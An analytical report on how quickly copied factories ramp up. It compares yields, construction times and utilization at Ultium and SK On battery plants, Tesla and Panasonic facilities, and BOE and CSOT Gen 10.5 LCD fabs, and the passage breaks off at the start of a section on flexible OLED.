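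It is less clear how much of this came from being the second Ultium plant, because the first, in Warren, Ohio, also did well. LG said Warren had kept a high yield from the start, according to Asia Business Daily's *'LG Energy Solution·GM Joint Venture' Ultium Cells' 2nd US Plant*. In April 2023, LG Energy Solution (2023) credited the plant's "stable operation" for part of its growth in battery shipments. Mike Anderson, a GM vice president, said Warren had beaten some of its efficiency targets in 2023, according to Voelcker's *How GM's Ultium Electric Car Revolution Went Off The Rails* (2024). These statements all come from the plant's owners, and none includes a yield figure. If they are right, LG made most of its improvement between the Polish and Ohio plants, and the Tennessee plant repeated Ohio's performance.

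Some of what Spring Hill inherited is known:

- The product. Ultium planned its plants around large pouch cells with the same nickel-based chemistry, as described in the Department of Energy's *Ultium Cells*. Engineers in Tennessee were starting with a cell that Warren had been making for a year and a half.
- The training. Warren was already using training simulators in September 2022, when it had more than 800 staff and was preparing to ramp up, according to GM Authority (2022). Spring Hill had 16 of them, on which new employees could practise the work of every production line. Kim had overseen their development.
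- The customer. Both plants supplied GM, so Spring Hill did not have to learn a new carmaker's requirements.

It probably also inherited a list of known faults. Fraunhofer recommends that plants keep an "error catalog" beside the machines, with a picture of each defect, its likely causes and its effect on the finished cell. One entry is "heavy edges", where the coating is too thick along the sides of the foil. The usual cause is the shape of the slot through which the machine spreads the slurry, and the thick edges can crack when a later machine rolls up the electrode. A new company has to discover such connections by ruining material, while a company opening its second plant for the same cell can start with the list if the first plant kept one.

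What Spring Hill inherited from Warren helped less with construction. Delays pushed the plant's opening from the end of 2023 into 2024, and it delivered its first cells two and a half years after building work began. How closely its machines and recipes match Warren's is not public, so it could be an exact copy or a standard design with local changes.

GM's battery modules are a useful comparison because the company had no working line to copy. GM designed a new automated process to assemble the modules, which hold 24 cells each. Each assembly line started at five modules an hour and was supposed to reach 30 in early 2023, but it fell short despite months of round-the-clock work on tolerances, alignment and glue. GM sold only 13,838 cars with Ultium batteries that year, which Voelcker attributes to a shortage of modules, not of buyers or cells. Cell making is harder than module assembly but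 was already familiar, and it ramped up well. GM had little trouble with modules in China, where another company had already proved the equipment.

### High yield, few orders

Ultium's later problems had little to do with yield. In December 2024, GM's finance chief said Warren was running at 80 percent of capacity, according to MarkLines' *GM's Ultium Cells battery plants running far from full capacity*. That figure measures utilization, not yield. That month LG celebrated Warren's 100 millionth cell. A GM module stores nine kilowatt-hours in 24 cells, or about 0.375 kilowatt-hours per cell, so 100 million cells hold about 37.5 GWh. That averages about 16 GWh a year over the 28 months since production began.

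Sales of electric cars in the United States slowed after the federal tax credit ended. About 850 workers at Warren had been laid off for seven months when Ultium announced their return in July 2026, according to *Ultium recharges Lordstown workforce* (The Vindicator, 2026). In August the company confirmed that it would restart production (Youd, 2026, *Ultium Cells to restart production at Ohio battery plant*). The timing suggests that weak demand led to the layoffs, and there is no sign that the plant's ability to make good cells had declined.

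Little more than a year after the Spring Hill plant opened, its owners decided to convert its lines to cheaper LFP cells, with commercial production for cars due by late 2027, according to GM's *Ultium Cells to upgrade Tennessee plant for low-cost EV battery cell production* (2025). Ultium has since spent $70 million converting part of one line to LFP cells for energy storage, which are now in mass production, according to AutoTechInsight's *Ultium Cells starts mass-producing LFP cells at Tennessee plant for ESS sector*. Some of what Spring Hill took over from Warren, such as the training in dry rooms, will still be useful, but Ultium will have to work out most of the coating settings again for the new material.

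### SK On in Georgia

SK On had both problems at the same plant. It opened a factory at Commerce, Georgia, in January 2022 and a second one in the state late that year. *SK Innovation's battery sales at record high, production yield improved* (Kim and Bin, 2023) reports that low yields troubled the company's plants in Georgia and Hungary. No yield figures are public for the plants in either place, so yields in Hungary can't be compared with those at Wrocław.

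In May 2023 SK On discussed its yields publicly, which industry officials said was a first. The company said yields had improved in the first quarter and that the improvement was worth 57.7 billion won, or about 44 million dollars. The battery business still lost 344.7 billion won that quarter, partly because in February SK On halted a line in Georgia for several weeks after a Ford electric pickup caught fire during checks before delivery. Yield counts only the faults a factory catches, and a bad cell that reaches the customer can cost far more than a scrapped one.

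All 12 lines at Commerce reached full operation in July 2025, three and a half years after the opening. SMM's *SK's US battery manufacturer is in full operation* (2025) put daily production at more than three times the level of a year earlier. Better yield can't account for most of the increase, because tripling output through yield alone would mean that SK On was scrapping over two thirds of its cells in mid-2024, more than a year after it reported progress. It is much more likely that some lines had been idle or running slowly until Hyundai, a major customer, brought its new car factory in Georgia to full production.

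The three and a half years are therefore a poor measure of how long SK On took to master the process. The lines may have been technically ready well before there was enough work for them, but it is impossible to tell how much earlier without yearly yield figures.

Full operation did not last. In March 2026 SK On laid off 958 people at Commerce, 37 percent of the workforce, leaving about 1,600. MarkLines' *SK On reduces Georgia plant workforce by 37% as EV demand falls* attributes the cut to falling demand for electric cars. If orders recover, SK On may have to train many new operators, which could raise the scrap rate again.

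SK On and Hyundai have opened another Georgia plant, a $5 billion factory in Bartow County. Initial production began in June 2026 (Hansen 2026, *SK and Hyundai open new $5B EV battery plant northwest of Atlanta*), although it was due to start in 2025. Hyundai's separate Georgia plant with LG also fell behind after officials detained Korean specialists in a 2025 immigration raid. SK On now has more than four years of experience in Georgia, but the new plant's output may not show how much that helps. Its nameplate capacity is 35 GWh, and with car sales this weak it is unclear when the owners will want all of it (Kothari, *Hyundai’s $5 Billion EV Battery Plant In Georgia Powers Up*).

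## Tesla's factories from Nevada to Shanghai and Berlin

Tesla, the American electric carmaker, has built two large factories in Shanghai, each in under a year. Both assemble products from battery cells that other companies make, so they avoided the serious trouble LG and SK On had making cells. Tesla's attempt to mass-produce a new cell of its own has taken far longer. The second Shanghai factory, though built quickly, made only about a fifth of its planned yearly output in its first year.

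### The over-automated Model 3 line

Tesla assembled the batteries for its first mass-market car, the Model 3, at the Nevada plant it shares with the Japanese cell maker Panasonic, and built the cars at its plant in Fremont, California. It wanted to automate both plants far more than was usual in the car industry. Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 but first reached that rate at the end of June 2018.

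In Nevada the main bottleneck was the automated line that joined cells into modules. Parts of it didn't work, so Tesla had people build modules by hand while engineers redesigned it. GM had much the same problem with its Ultium modules five years later. At Fremont, Tesla installed a complicated network of conveyors to bring parts to the assembly line, but later tore it out. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors about a robot that was supposed to lay glass-fibre mats on top of battery packs but kept failing to pick them up. Engineers tested what the mats did and found that the car was no noisier without them, so Tesla dropped both the mats and the robot.

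In April 2018 Musk admitted that Tesla had automated too much and called it his mistake. Two months later Tesla opened another assembly line, with far fewer robots, in a large tent beside the factory. Model 3 production averaged roughly 4,300 cars a week in the third quarter of 2018, according to Tesla (2018). Tesla made 53,239 Model 3s that quarter and 79,837 in the same quarter of 2019. Utilization rose from 61 to 91 percent, based on the capacity of 350,000 cars a year that Tesla listed in 2019.

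Intel's Copy Exactly method depends on the original line being worth copying. A company that had copied the Model 3 line in early 2018 would also have copied its problems, including the conveyors and the mat robot.

### Shanghai in ten months

In Shanghai, Tesla built the same car in a simpler factory. It broke ground in January 2019, and by October the plant was ready for production and building complete cars on a trial basis, according to Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019). The research group Epoch AI has since used the project as a benchmark for fast factory construction.

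Tesla also said that Shanghai cost about 65 percent less per unit of yearly capacity than its Model 3 production system in the United States. It didn't explain what the comparison included. Tesla had spent money on machinery for the American system that it later removed, and the American figure may include battery work in Nevada that Shanghai did not yet do. Construction is also cheaper in China.

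The cost of Tesla's next American line gives a rough idea of how much the simpler design saved. At Fremont, Tesla used lessons from Shanghai to install a line for the Model Y, a closely related car, and forecast that it would cost about 50 percent less per unit of capacity than the older Model 3 system. Shanghai had cost 65 percent less, so Tesla expected to get about three quarters of that saving in California, without Chinese construction costs. Some of the expected saving probably came from putting the line in an existing plant.

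Tesla could not yet sell the cars when the plant was "production ready". The central government approved Tesla as a manufacturer on 17 October, TechNode (2019) reported, but the company still had to finalize its licence. Customers received the first cars in December, according to *Shanghai Gigafactory underpins Tesla's 10-million-EV milestone* (2026), a page from the Lin-gang Special Area, where the plant stands. Sixth Tone had reported that deliveries would begin slightly later, in the first quarter of 2020.

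Production also ramped up quickly. Tesla had aimed to build at least 1,000 cars a week by the end of 2019. In January 2020 it said it had demonstrated that it could build more than 3,000 a week at the plant, not counting battery packs, which it had only just begun to assemble there. The plant's capacity has since grown from 150,000 cars a year to more than 950,000. Tesla delivered nearly 468,000 Shanghai-built cars in the first half of 2026, a yearly rate of about 936,000, so the plant is running close to capacity.

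### Berlin

Tesla chose a site at Grünheide, near Berlin, in November 2019 and began clearing trees early the next year. It had hoped to start production in Europe in 2021 but did not deliver the first cars until March 2022.

German law let Tesla build its Berlin factory on provisional permits while the authorities considered the main application. Tesla risked having to tear everything down if they refused, and it couldn't sell cars from the plant without final approval. The factory was largely finished when Tesla held an open day there in October 2021, and the approval came five months later. Local residents and environmental groups had objected to the forest clearance and the plant's water use. Tesla had also slowed the process by adding a cell factory to its application, which led to another round of public consultation.

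When Tesla built its second plant in Shanghai, by contrast, Lin-gang's administration designed the construction plan and reviewed every step from land acquisition onwards, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025). An authority that has planned a project itself is unlikely to delay it, but it may also be less inclined to listen to people living nearby.

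Berlin ramped up more slowly once it had opened, which permits don't explain. It reached 3,000 cars a week in December 2022, nine months after the first deliveries, and 5,000 a week the following March. Part of the reason is probably that Tesla had redesigned more. It planned large single-piece castings for the front and rear of the body, a new paint system and a battery pack built around its new 4680 cell. In October 2020 Musk warned that so much new technology meant significant production risk, and said Fremont and Shanghai would adopt it in about two years, once it was proven. The new cell wasn't ready in time, so Berlin opened with an older one.

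The ramp times aren't directly comparable, because Shanghai's rate of 3,000 cars a week excluded battery pack production and Berlin opened during an industry-wide parts shortage. But Shanghai started with a car that Tesla had been building for two years, while in Berlin Tesla had to learn new processes and train a new workforce at the same time.

The Berlin factory can now build more than 375,000 cars a year, compared with the 500,000 originally planned. Industriemagazin's *Tesla* reported in October 2026 that Tesla wanted to add a huge new hall there even though output had recently fallen. In November the company said it would invest three billion euros in the site, according to Tageblatt's *Tesla will drei Milliarden Euro in Werk in Grünheide stecken* (2026).

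### Why cells are harder than cars

A car plant stamps and welds a body, paints it, and then fits thousands of parts, most of which arrive finished. If a door doesn't close properly, workers notice within hours and adjust it, and faulty cars can usually be fixed with some extra work. In a battery cell plant, a coating fault can take weeks to show, and the plant usually has to scrap the cells.

A carmaker can also replace a failed robot with people, as Tesla did in its tent. Cell makers can hardly ever do this, because nobody can coat 60 metres of foil a minute by hand with a thin, even layer of powder.

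Tesla's fast start in Shanghai depended on leaving cell production to others. Robert Meyer, who leads the cell factory in Grünheide, says in Battery-News' *Battery Cells "Made in Grünheide"* (2026) that the Shanghai plant buys its cells from Chinese manufacturers and that Europe has no comparable group of suppliers. The ten months therefore covered only the easier part of making an electric car. Batteries still constrain Tesla, whose *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) names battery pack capacity as the main limit on increasing vehicle production.

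### The 4680 cell

At its Battery Day in September 2020, Tesla presented a larger cylindrical cell, 46 mm wide and 80 mm tall, called the 4680. In its October filing, Tesla (2020) said that making cells in-house would help it expand rapidly. It aimed to have a pilot line with a capacity of 10 GWh a year within about a year, then annual capacity of 100 GWh by 2022 and 3,000 GWh by 2030.

Much of the expected saving depended on dry coating, which presses dry powder onto the foil instead of spreading a wet slurry. This removes the drying ovens, the solvent and the equipment for recovering it, so a dry line needs less space, money and energy. But Tesla had no working factory to copy, and the process proved very hard to run at high speed, particularly for the cathode.

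Tesla announced its 100 millionth 4680 cell in September 2024. If each cell holds about 0.09 kilowatt-hours, Tesla had made around 9 GWh in the four years since Battery Day, less than a tenth of the annual capacity it had planned for 2022. Installed capacity has grown quickly since. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists 40 GWh a year for the 4680 lines in Texas, and the next quarter's update lists more than 40 GWh, still under half of the 2022 target. Both updates state that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate, and neither gives the Texas lines' output or yield.

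Tesla had planned to make the cell at Grünheide too. After the United States introduced generous subsidies for American-made cells in 2022, Tesla prioritized production there and postponed the German line. It has now revived the plan. The cell line was absent from Tesla's capacity table for the first quarter of 2026 but was listed as under construction in the second quarter. Tesla intends to start production in 2027 and eventually make up to 18 GWh a year.

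Meyer admits that making cells in Germany has little cost advantage, and calls it a strategic decision to make Tesla less dependent on suppliers. He expects the ramp to benefit "enormously" from Texas, where he says Tesla has already worked out how to make such a complex product in large numbers. That is plausible, though LG could have made much the same claim about Wrocław. Tesla plans to hire more than 1,500 people for the cell factory and doesn't require experience in cell making, so the know-how will have to come from Texas through training, shared data and visiting engineers.

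### Panasonic's copy in Kansas

Copying a cell plant is easier than the 4680 suggests, because Tesla was inventing that cell's production process as it went. Panasonic's plant at De Soto, Kansas, is a fairer example. It makes the 2170, a smaller cylindrical cell that Panasonic has produced in Nevada since 2017. Panasonic said it would install labour-saving lines in Kansas and expected productivity about 20 percent higher than in Nevada, so the plant follows a standard design with changes rather than being an exact copy.

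Construction began in November 2022 and the plant opened on 14 July 2025. That took 32 months, eight months longer than the upper end of McKinsey's best-practice range, even though the cell was familiar.

Panasonic planned a capacity of about 32 GWh a year in Kansas, which would have brought its two American plants to about 73 GWh (Bonner, 2026, *Panasonic to convert Kansas EV battery factory for data centre applications*). Eleven months after opening, the Kansas plant had four production lines running and 1,800 employees, 45 percent of the 4,000 projected for full capacity (Chilson, 2026, *Panasonic to shift some Kansas production lines*). Panasonic told Chilson that customer demand would continue to determine the pace. It had already delayed full production as American support for electric cars weakened, and it now plans to use part of the plant for data-centre batteries, with the first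 cells due between mid-2028 and early 2029.

Without a yield figure, it is impossible to tell how well Panasonic copied its lines.

### The Shanghai Megapack plant

Tesla's second Shanghai factory makes the Megapack, a battery the size of a shipping container that stores electricity for power grids. It is Tesla's first storage-battery plant outside the United States and follows a larger one at Lathrop, California. Construction began on 23 May 2024, and production began under nine months later, on 11 February 2025. The city government says this was three months faster than the Shanghai car plant, which it says took 12 months. Tesla says the car plant took ten, and the city may be counting up to the first deliveries.

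Like the car plant, the Megapack plant buys its cells. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in October 2025 that all the cells for the company's stationary storage products came from China, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Tesla reports record energy storage deployments and profit*.

The plant should eventually make 10,000 Megapacks a year, or nearly 40 GWh, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory ships 1,000th Megapack to Europe*. In 2025 it made more than 2,000, a figure that Tesla North's *Tesla's Shanghai Megafactory Doubles Output in Just 5 Months* credits to People's Daily Online. At 3.9 megawatt-hours each, 2,000 Megapacks store 7.8 GWh. The plant's utilization depends heavily on what that is compared with:

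| Capacity used for comparison | Possible output in 2025 (GWh) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Planned 10,000 units, whole year | 39.0 | 20% |
| Planned 10,000 units, from 11 February | 34.6 | 23% |
| Installed 20 GWh, whole year | 20.0 | 39% |
| Installed 20 GWh, from 11 February | 17.8 | 44% |

The last two rows use the installed capacity that Tesla reported in both of its updates for the first half of 2026, which was half the planned figure. Capacity that Tesla had not yet installed therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between 7.8 and 39 GWh. If even less was installed during 2025, the plant used its capacity more fully than the table suggests.

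The plant finished its 1,000th Megapack on 29 July 2025, after 168 days, at an average of 6.0 a day. It made the next thousand in the remaining 155 days of the year, or 6.5 a day. Output normally rises more than that while workers are still learning to build a product. If production had risen steadily from zero, the plant would have been making about 12 a day by the end of July, nearly twice its average for the rest of the year. The small increase hints that something other than skill was limiting production.

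But "more than 2,000" is vague. If the true total was 2,300, the later average was 8.4 a day, which looks more like an ordinary ramp-up. Lin-gang Special Area (2025) described production at the plant as ramping up in the third quarter.

Weak demand may be slowing the Shanghai plant. Tesla's storage business as a whole grew in 2025, with quarterly deployments adding up to 46.7 GWh. But the Shanghai plant serves customers outside the United States, which avoids American tariffs, as Taneja explained in ESS News' *Tesla Energy up 84%, 43.5 GWh deployed last 12 months* (2025). It can't easily fill American orders when the California plant is full, and abroad it has to compete with Chinese manufacturers that also make their own cells.

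Tesla deployed 13.7 GWh of storage in the third quarter of 2026, less than the roughly 15.9 GWh analysts had expected (Lambert, *Tesla energy revenue drops 16% as it refunds customers over tariffs*, 2026). In April, Musk had called demand for the Megapack "very strong", while Taneja described deployments as "lumpy" and warned of growing competition (Energy-Storage.News, *Tesla reports declines in quarterly energy storage revenues and deployments*, 2026). Deployments also lag production because a Megapack can spend months at sea or on a customer's site before it counts as deployed.

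A shortage of cells may also have slowed production in Shanghai, since CATL, one of Tesla's suppliers, ran its own plants at 97 percent of capacity in 2025. Assembly seems less likely to have been the main problem, because Tesla's California plant had already reached its planned 40 GWh. Even so, Tesla described production in Shanghai as still ramping up in mid-2026, well over a year after the plant built its first Megapack.

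In 2025 the plant took 323 days to make what it would make in 73 days at its planned rate. If Tesla had spent twice as long on construction and opened the plant at its planned rate, its total output would have passed the real plant's within eleven weeks of opening, provided there were enough cells and customers.

Tesla has opened a third Megapack plant before bringing its Shanghai plant up to its planned size. Production has begun near Houston, as Critchley (2026) reported in *Under the hood*, and Tesla plans a capacity of 50 GWh a year there. The Houston plant makes a new model, the Megapack 3, so Tesla can't simply copy its production process from Shanghai or California.

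## LCD fabs from Gen 8.5 to Gen 10.5

Tesla's Shanghai Megapack plant was still ramping up well over a year after it opened. BOE Technology, China's largest panel maker, was faster with a far more complicated factory. Its Hefei fab, the first in the world to make liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) on Gen 10.5 glass, reached its full planned size about a year after mass production began. BOE and a Chinese rival, TCL CSOT (CSOT), have since built three more fabs for the same size of glass, so their speed can be compared with that of the first.

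### Making an LCD panel

An LCD panel consists of two sheets of glass with a thin layer of liquid crystal between them. Each coloured dot in the picture has its own transistor, which sets the voltage across the crystal and so controls how much light from behind gets through. Production has four main steps:

1. Transistor array: machines coat a sheet of glass with thin films of metal, insulator and semiconductor. They pattern the films by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, then etching away whatever the coating leaves exposed.
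2. Colour filter: similar machines print a black grid and red, green and blue dots on a second sheet.
3. Cell: a machine places drops of liquid crystal on one sheet and seals the other on top. Cutters then divide the pair into panels.
4. Module: the panel gets polarizing films, driver chips and a backlight, often at another plant. CSOT's two Gen 10.5 fabs are in Shenzhen, but it does some of this work in Huizhou.

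An LCD panel's transistor array needs a handful of masks, while an advanced chip needs dozens. CSOT's Gen 8.6 fab in Guangzhou uses four, according to LEDinside's *TCL CSOT’s T9 Line Prepares for MicroLED Production*. The finest lines on a television panel are a few microns wide, roughly a hundred times wider than those on a leading-edge chip.

The difficulty comes from the size of the product. A 4K television has about 25 million coloured dots, and one bad spot can ruin the whole screen. If fatal defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square metre, a panel of area *A* has an expected yield of

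yield = e^(−*DA*)

A 65-inch panel covers about 1.17 square metres. To get a yield of 97 percent, a fab can have no more than about one fatal defect per 38 square metres, or nearly four sheets of Gen 10.5 glass.

LCD makers find these defects much sooner than battery makers find theirs. LCD engineers can test the transistors electrically before joining the two sheets, repair some faults with a laser, and light up the panel soon after assembly.

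### Why makers moved to larger glass

A Gen 8.5 sheet measures 2.2 by 2.5 metres. Gen 10.5 glass has 80 percent more area, and BOE planned to cut eight 65-inch panels from each sheet, according to TrendForce (2015). Only three panels of that size fit on a Gen 8.5 sheet, though makers can use some of the leftover glass for smaller screens. For large televisions, the gain in panels per sheet is therefore much greater than 80 percent.

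Larger glass should also spread the cost of machines over more panels. In *Gen-10 Fabs Will Create Upheaval in the Display Market*, the consultant Ian Hendy gives the rule of thumb that profit rises in proportion to the area of the sheet, while capital cost rises only with the square root of the area. By that rule, a Gen 10.5 line costs about 34 percent more than a Gen 8.5 line, or a quarter less per square metre of glass.

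Actual budgets don't show such a clear advantage. BOE's second Gen 10.5 fab, in Wuhan, cost 46 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's BOE to Spend USD583.7 Million to Expand 10.5-Gen LCD Panel Output*. That is about 38,700 yuan per square metre of monthly capacity. The figure for CSOT's Guangzhou fab, which uses smaller Gen 8.6 glass, is about 33,200 yuan. The Guangzhou fab opened several years later, when machines may have been cheaper, so the comparison doesn't refute Hendy's rule. But a company that can't sell enough 65- and 75-inch panels may get little benefit from the larger glass, and Hendy warns that fabs often end up making smaller sizes than planned.

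### BOE's Hefei fab

BOE broke ground in Hefei on 2 December 2015. *BOE unveils Hefei plant for massive LCD panels* (Chu, 2015) reported a budget of 40 billion yuan (about $6.25 billion), a capacity of 90,000 sheets a month and a production start in the second quarter of 2018. BOE later raised the design capacity to 120,000 sheets.

Applied Materials (2016) announced that by November 2016 BOE had ordered several of its machines for depositing thin films. BOE's president said he chose Applied Materials partly because the two companies had worked together on earlier projects, and that a fast production ramp and high yield were priorities.

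The fab made its first panels in December 2017, which BOE (2017) described as ahead of schedule. ETNews put the gain at six months, against an original goal of the second half of 2018. But mass production began in March 2018, at most three months ahead of the target BOE gave at the groundbreaking.

That month BOE had to deny press reports that the new fab was in trouble. BOE said in a notice to investors, *关于媒体报道的澄清公告* (2018), that Hefei's overall yield had already passed 70 percent. LG's battery plant in Poland had a similar yield the year after LG completed it.

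IHS Markit's *Chinese Panel Makers Starting to Dominate Large LCD TV Panel Market* (2019) estimated that Hefei reached its maximum of 120,000 sheets a month in the first quarter of 2019, 10 to 12 months after mass production began and 37 to 40 months after groundbreaking. Industry observers had expected a longer ramp because nobody had made panels on such large glass before. The IHS Markit figure is an outside estimate of how much glass the fab processed, and it doesn't include yield. At 70 percent yield, 120,000 sheets would give as many good panels as 84,000 sheets at 100 percent yield.

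Sales suggest that yield had improved a good deal by then. By the end of 2018, BOE was the largest supplier of panels of 60 inches and over, and in the first quarter of 2019 it shipped 29 percent of the world total.

BOE's Gen 8.5 fab in Fuzhou shows how well a more familiar line can run. It started ramping up in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *BOE Technology*. In January 2018 it processed 131,000 sheets with a yield of 96.7 percent, and BOE expected 150,000 sheets and a yield of 97.4 percent in March. Hefei would have had to cut its fatal defects about twelvefold to get from 70 to 97 percent on panels of the same size. Fuzhou may have had an easier task if its panels were smaller, because the defect density that gives 97.4 percent on 43-inch panels would give only about 94 percent on 65-inch ones.

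The fabs differed less in how long they took to reach full capacity. China Electronics News (2019) reported that two fabs in Chengdu and Xianyang, which use Gen 8.6 glass, slightly larger than Gen 8.5, lit their first panels during 2018. According to IHS Markit, both were at full capacity by the first quarter of 2019, so they took 15 months at most. Hefei took between 12 and 15 months from its first panels, even though it was the first Gen 10.5 fab.

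### Were the later fabs faster?

The table compares the four fabs. "Mass production" is the companies' own term, and they may not all mean the same thing by it.

| Fab | Construction began | First panels | Mass production | Months from construction start to mass production | Months from mass production to full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOE Hefei | December 2015 | December 2017 | March 2018 | 27 | 10–12 |
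| CSOT t6, Shenzhen | November 2016 | November 2018 | January–March 2019 | 26–28 | probably 12 or less |
| BOE Wuhan | — | September 2019 | December 2019 | — | perhaps 15 |
| CSOT t7, Shenzhen | by November 2018 | — | by March 2021 | about 28 | — |

CSOT built t6 at almost exactly BOE's pace. It started construction in November 2016, sealed the roof a year later and was moving in the main machines by June 2018, according to its parent company, TCL (2018). It held a ceremony for the start of production in November 2018, when TCL (2018) also announced that construction of t7 had begun. TCL Technology's *Annual Report 2020 (Summary)* (2021) says t6 "continued to operate at full capacity" in 2020, so it had probably reached full capacity by the end of 2019.

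However, t6 was CSOT's first fab for this size of glass, not a copy of BOE's Hefei fab, and CSOT could not simply use BOE's recipes. A fairer test of copying is whether each company's second fab was faster than its first.

CSOT's t7 shows no sign of a gain in speed. The 28 months in the table run from reports that construction had started to reports that the first phase was in production, so the true time could be somewhat longer or shorter. The pandemic also occurred during this period.

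BOE lit the first panel at Wuhan about 26 months after setting up the project company in July 2017, compared with 32 months at Hefei. Most of the time saved could have come before construction, since Hefei's company had existed for more than seven months when BOE broke ground there. Both sites took about three months to go from first panels to mass production.

BOE's Wuhan fab started slowly. Caixin's *BOE Technology to Build $7 Billion LCD Plant in Wuhan* (2017) reported a planned initial capacity of 120,000 sheets a month. But the fab's revenue was only 572 million yuan in the first nine months of 2020, according to BOE's *2021 年非公开发行 A 股股票募集资金使用的可行性分析报告* (2021), a study for a share issue. The Hefei fab, which has the same design capacity, took in 15.2 billion yuan that year, so Wuhan's average monthly revenue was about five percent of Hefei's.

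Wuhan was under lockdown for part of that time. The figure may also understate output, because Chinese accounting rules then let companies subtract trial-production sales from the cost of a new plant instead of reporting them as revenue. At the end of September the fab owed its suppliers 542 million yuan, mostly for materials, which seems high for a factory with almost no sales.

By March 2021 BOE was planning to add capacity for 25,000 sheets a month at Wuhan, so the original lines were probably at or near full capacity. BOE had reserved the space when it built the fab, according to SMM's *BOE plans to expand the TFT-LCD production line by 3.775 billion yuan* (2021). The expansion cost about 151,000 yuan per sheet of monthly capacity, against 383,000 for the original plant, so adding machines in the reserved space seems to have been much cheaper than copying the whole fab would have been.

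The second fabs were at best a few months faster, probably because BOE's Hefei plant was already close to a copy of its earlier fabs. BOE had started up Gen 8 fabs in Beijing, Hefei, Chongqing and Fuzhou, and the new plant used much the same process on larger machines. Experience with the process also does little to speed up pouring concrete or delivering tools. Construction itself can get faster, though. CSOT's t6 took about a year to reach the roof, while the main structure of its newest fab, for OLED screens, was finished in 151 days, according to TCL CSOT (2026). CSOT still has to fit out that building and install the machines.

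### A glass plant next door

A sheet of Gen 10.5 glass covers almost ten square metres and is very thin, so it is hard to transport far without damage. According to Hendy, the industry largely accepted that glass for fabs of this size would have to come from a plant on the same site.

The American glassmaker Corning announced its Hefei plant in December 2015, the same month BOE broke ground on its fab next door. Corning began sending BOE production samples in late 2017, about when the fab lit its first panels, and officially opened the plant in May 2018 (Corning, 2018).

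Capacity figures normally include only the glass sheets for the transistor array, but each of these needs a matching sheet for the colour filter. At 120,000 array sheets a month, the Hefei fab would use 240,000 sheets in total, or about one every eleven seconds.

A company copying such a fab therefore also needs a glass plant, which it usually doesn't own. If the glass plant is six months late, the fab may have to wait, even if BOE installs its machines quickly. Only a few companies can make this glass, and Hendy expected them to demand good terms before building new furnaces. TCL Technology cited glass and chip shortages and delays to new fabs as reasons for tight panel supply in 2021.

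All four fabs in the table are in China, close to suppliers and television makers, so they don't show how well companies could copy a Gen 10.5 fab abroad. An LCD proposal by Sharp and the Indian group Adani may provide a test. In January 2026, DIGITIMES's *10.5G panel line* described it as a test of whether India could build a panel supply chain from scratch.

### City money

BOE put in only 2 billion yuan, or 8.33 percent, of the 24 billion yuan in share capital of the Hefei fab's project company, according to its 2022 notice about a later share purchase, *关于受让合肥京东方显示技术有限公司部分股权暨关联交易的公告*. Investment vehicles backed by the local authorities put in the rest and agreed to vote with BOE, which gave BOE control of the fab.

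The local investors asked for little in return. In 2022 BOE proposed to buy out one of them for 7.28 billion yuan, only seven percent more than the 6.8 billion invested in the stake at least four years earlier. Elsewhere, a company owned by the city of Fuzhou lent BOE 10.9 billion yuan without interest and later forgave 6.3 billion of it. In Shenzhen, a local industrial fund invested in t7 alongside TCL and CSOT.

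This support probably did little to shorten any single project. Its main effect was to let BOE start more of them. At Hefei, BOE's own share was about five percent of the planned cost. At that rate, the money to build one fab alone would have covered BOE's share of twenty, though the company would have run short of machines, glass or customers before it built that many.

Private investors might have built fewer fabs. Hefei made a profit of 3.9 million yuan on sales of 15.2 billion yuan in 2020. In 2021, after panel prices had risen, its profit was 3.3 billion yuan. Concern about overcapacity was already common when BOE broke ground. That month, IHS analyst David Hsieh counted 28 display fabs due in China by 2018 and asked whether there would be a long-term oversupply, according to Information Display's *China Continues to Expand Display Operations*.

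### Announced and built capacity

Hendy found that display makers build only about half of the capacity they announce. He argues that companies exaggerate their plans partly to discourage competitors from investing. He doesn't say which announcements he counted, or how long he waited before treating a project as unbuilt, so "half" is a rough estimate.

Gen 10.5 did somewhat better. Hendy cited an IHS figure of up to 735,000 sheets a month for all the fabs that companies had announced or were thought to be considering. The four fabs in the table add up to about 428,000, or 58 percent of that, counting t6 at the 98,000 it reached in 2020 and the others at their design capacity. Wuhan's planned expansion would raise the share to 62 percent, and a fifth fab, which Foxconn and Sharp were building in Guangzhou, would raise it further. But only the first phase of t7 was in production by March 2021.

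A single fab's planned capacity can rise or fall. BOE raised its Hefei fab from 90,000 sheets to 120,000. CSOT first planned 120,000 for its fab, according to Display Daily, then settled on 90,000 and later got another 8,000 out of it. Halving the planned capacity of every announced fab would therefore be a mistake. Hendy's figure is more useful for a whole industry's plans, where some projects go ahead and others are dropped.

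Counting announced fabs as capacity can greatly inflate growth estimates. Hendy thought the planned Gen 10 fabs could add up to 60 percent to the world's capacity for large panels. Over five years, that growth would mean a doubling time of 7.4 years. If companies built only half the planned capacity, growth would be 30 percent and the doubling time would be 13.2 years. Orders for deposition machines, or construction of a glass furnace next door, are better evidence that a fab will be built because they are expensive to cancel.

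Fabs that close also have to be subtracted from a count of new ones. Hendy estimated that companies start withdrawing old capacity two to ten years after a wave of larger fabs arrives. Sharp's Gen 10 fab at Sakai in Japan handled the largest glass in the industry until BOE's Hefei fab opened. It stopped production in August 2024, more than six years after BOE made its first Gen 10.5 panels.

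## Flexible OLED lines at Samsung Display and Chinese panel makers

BOE brought its first Gen 10.5 LCD fab to full capacity in about a year, but it has had far more trouble with flexible OLED, the type of screen in most expensive phones. The line it opened in Chengdu in October 2017 was the second of its kind in the world, according to Yicai Global's *China first sixth generation flexible AMOLED factory mass produces ahead of schedule*. Samsung Display, the South Korean company that pioneered these screens, is still ahead nine years later.

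### Why flexible OLED is harder than LCD

Unlike an LCD, an OLED (organic light-emitting diode) panel has no backlight. Each coloured dot produces its own light when a current flows through a thin organic film. A flexible panel also has a plastic base instead of glass. Four steps cause most of the extra difficulty:

1. Plastic substrate: machines spread liquid polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic, on a sheet of glass and bake it solid. The glass supports the plastic through the fab until a laser separates them near the end. Dust or bubbles in the plastic can break the layers above, and the laser can ruin a panel that is almost finished.
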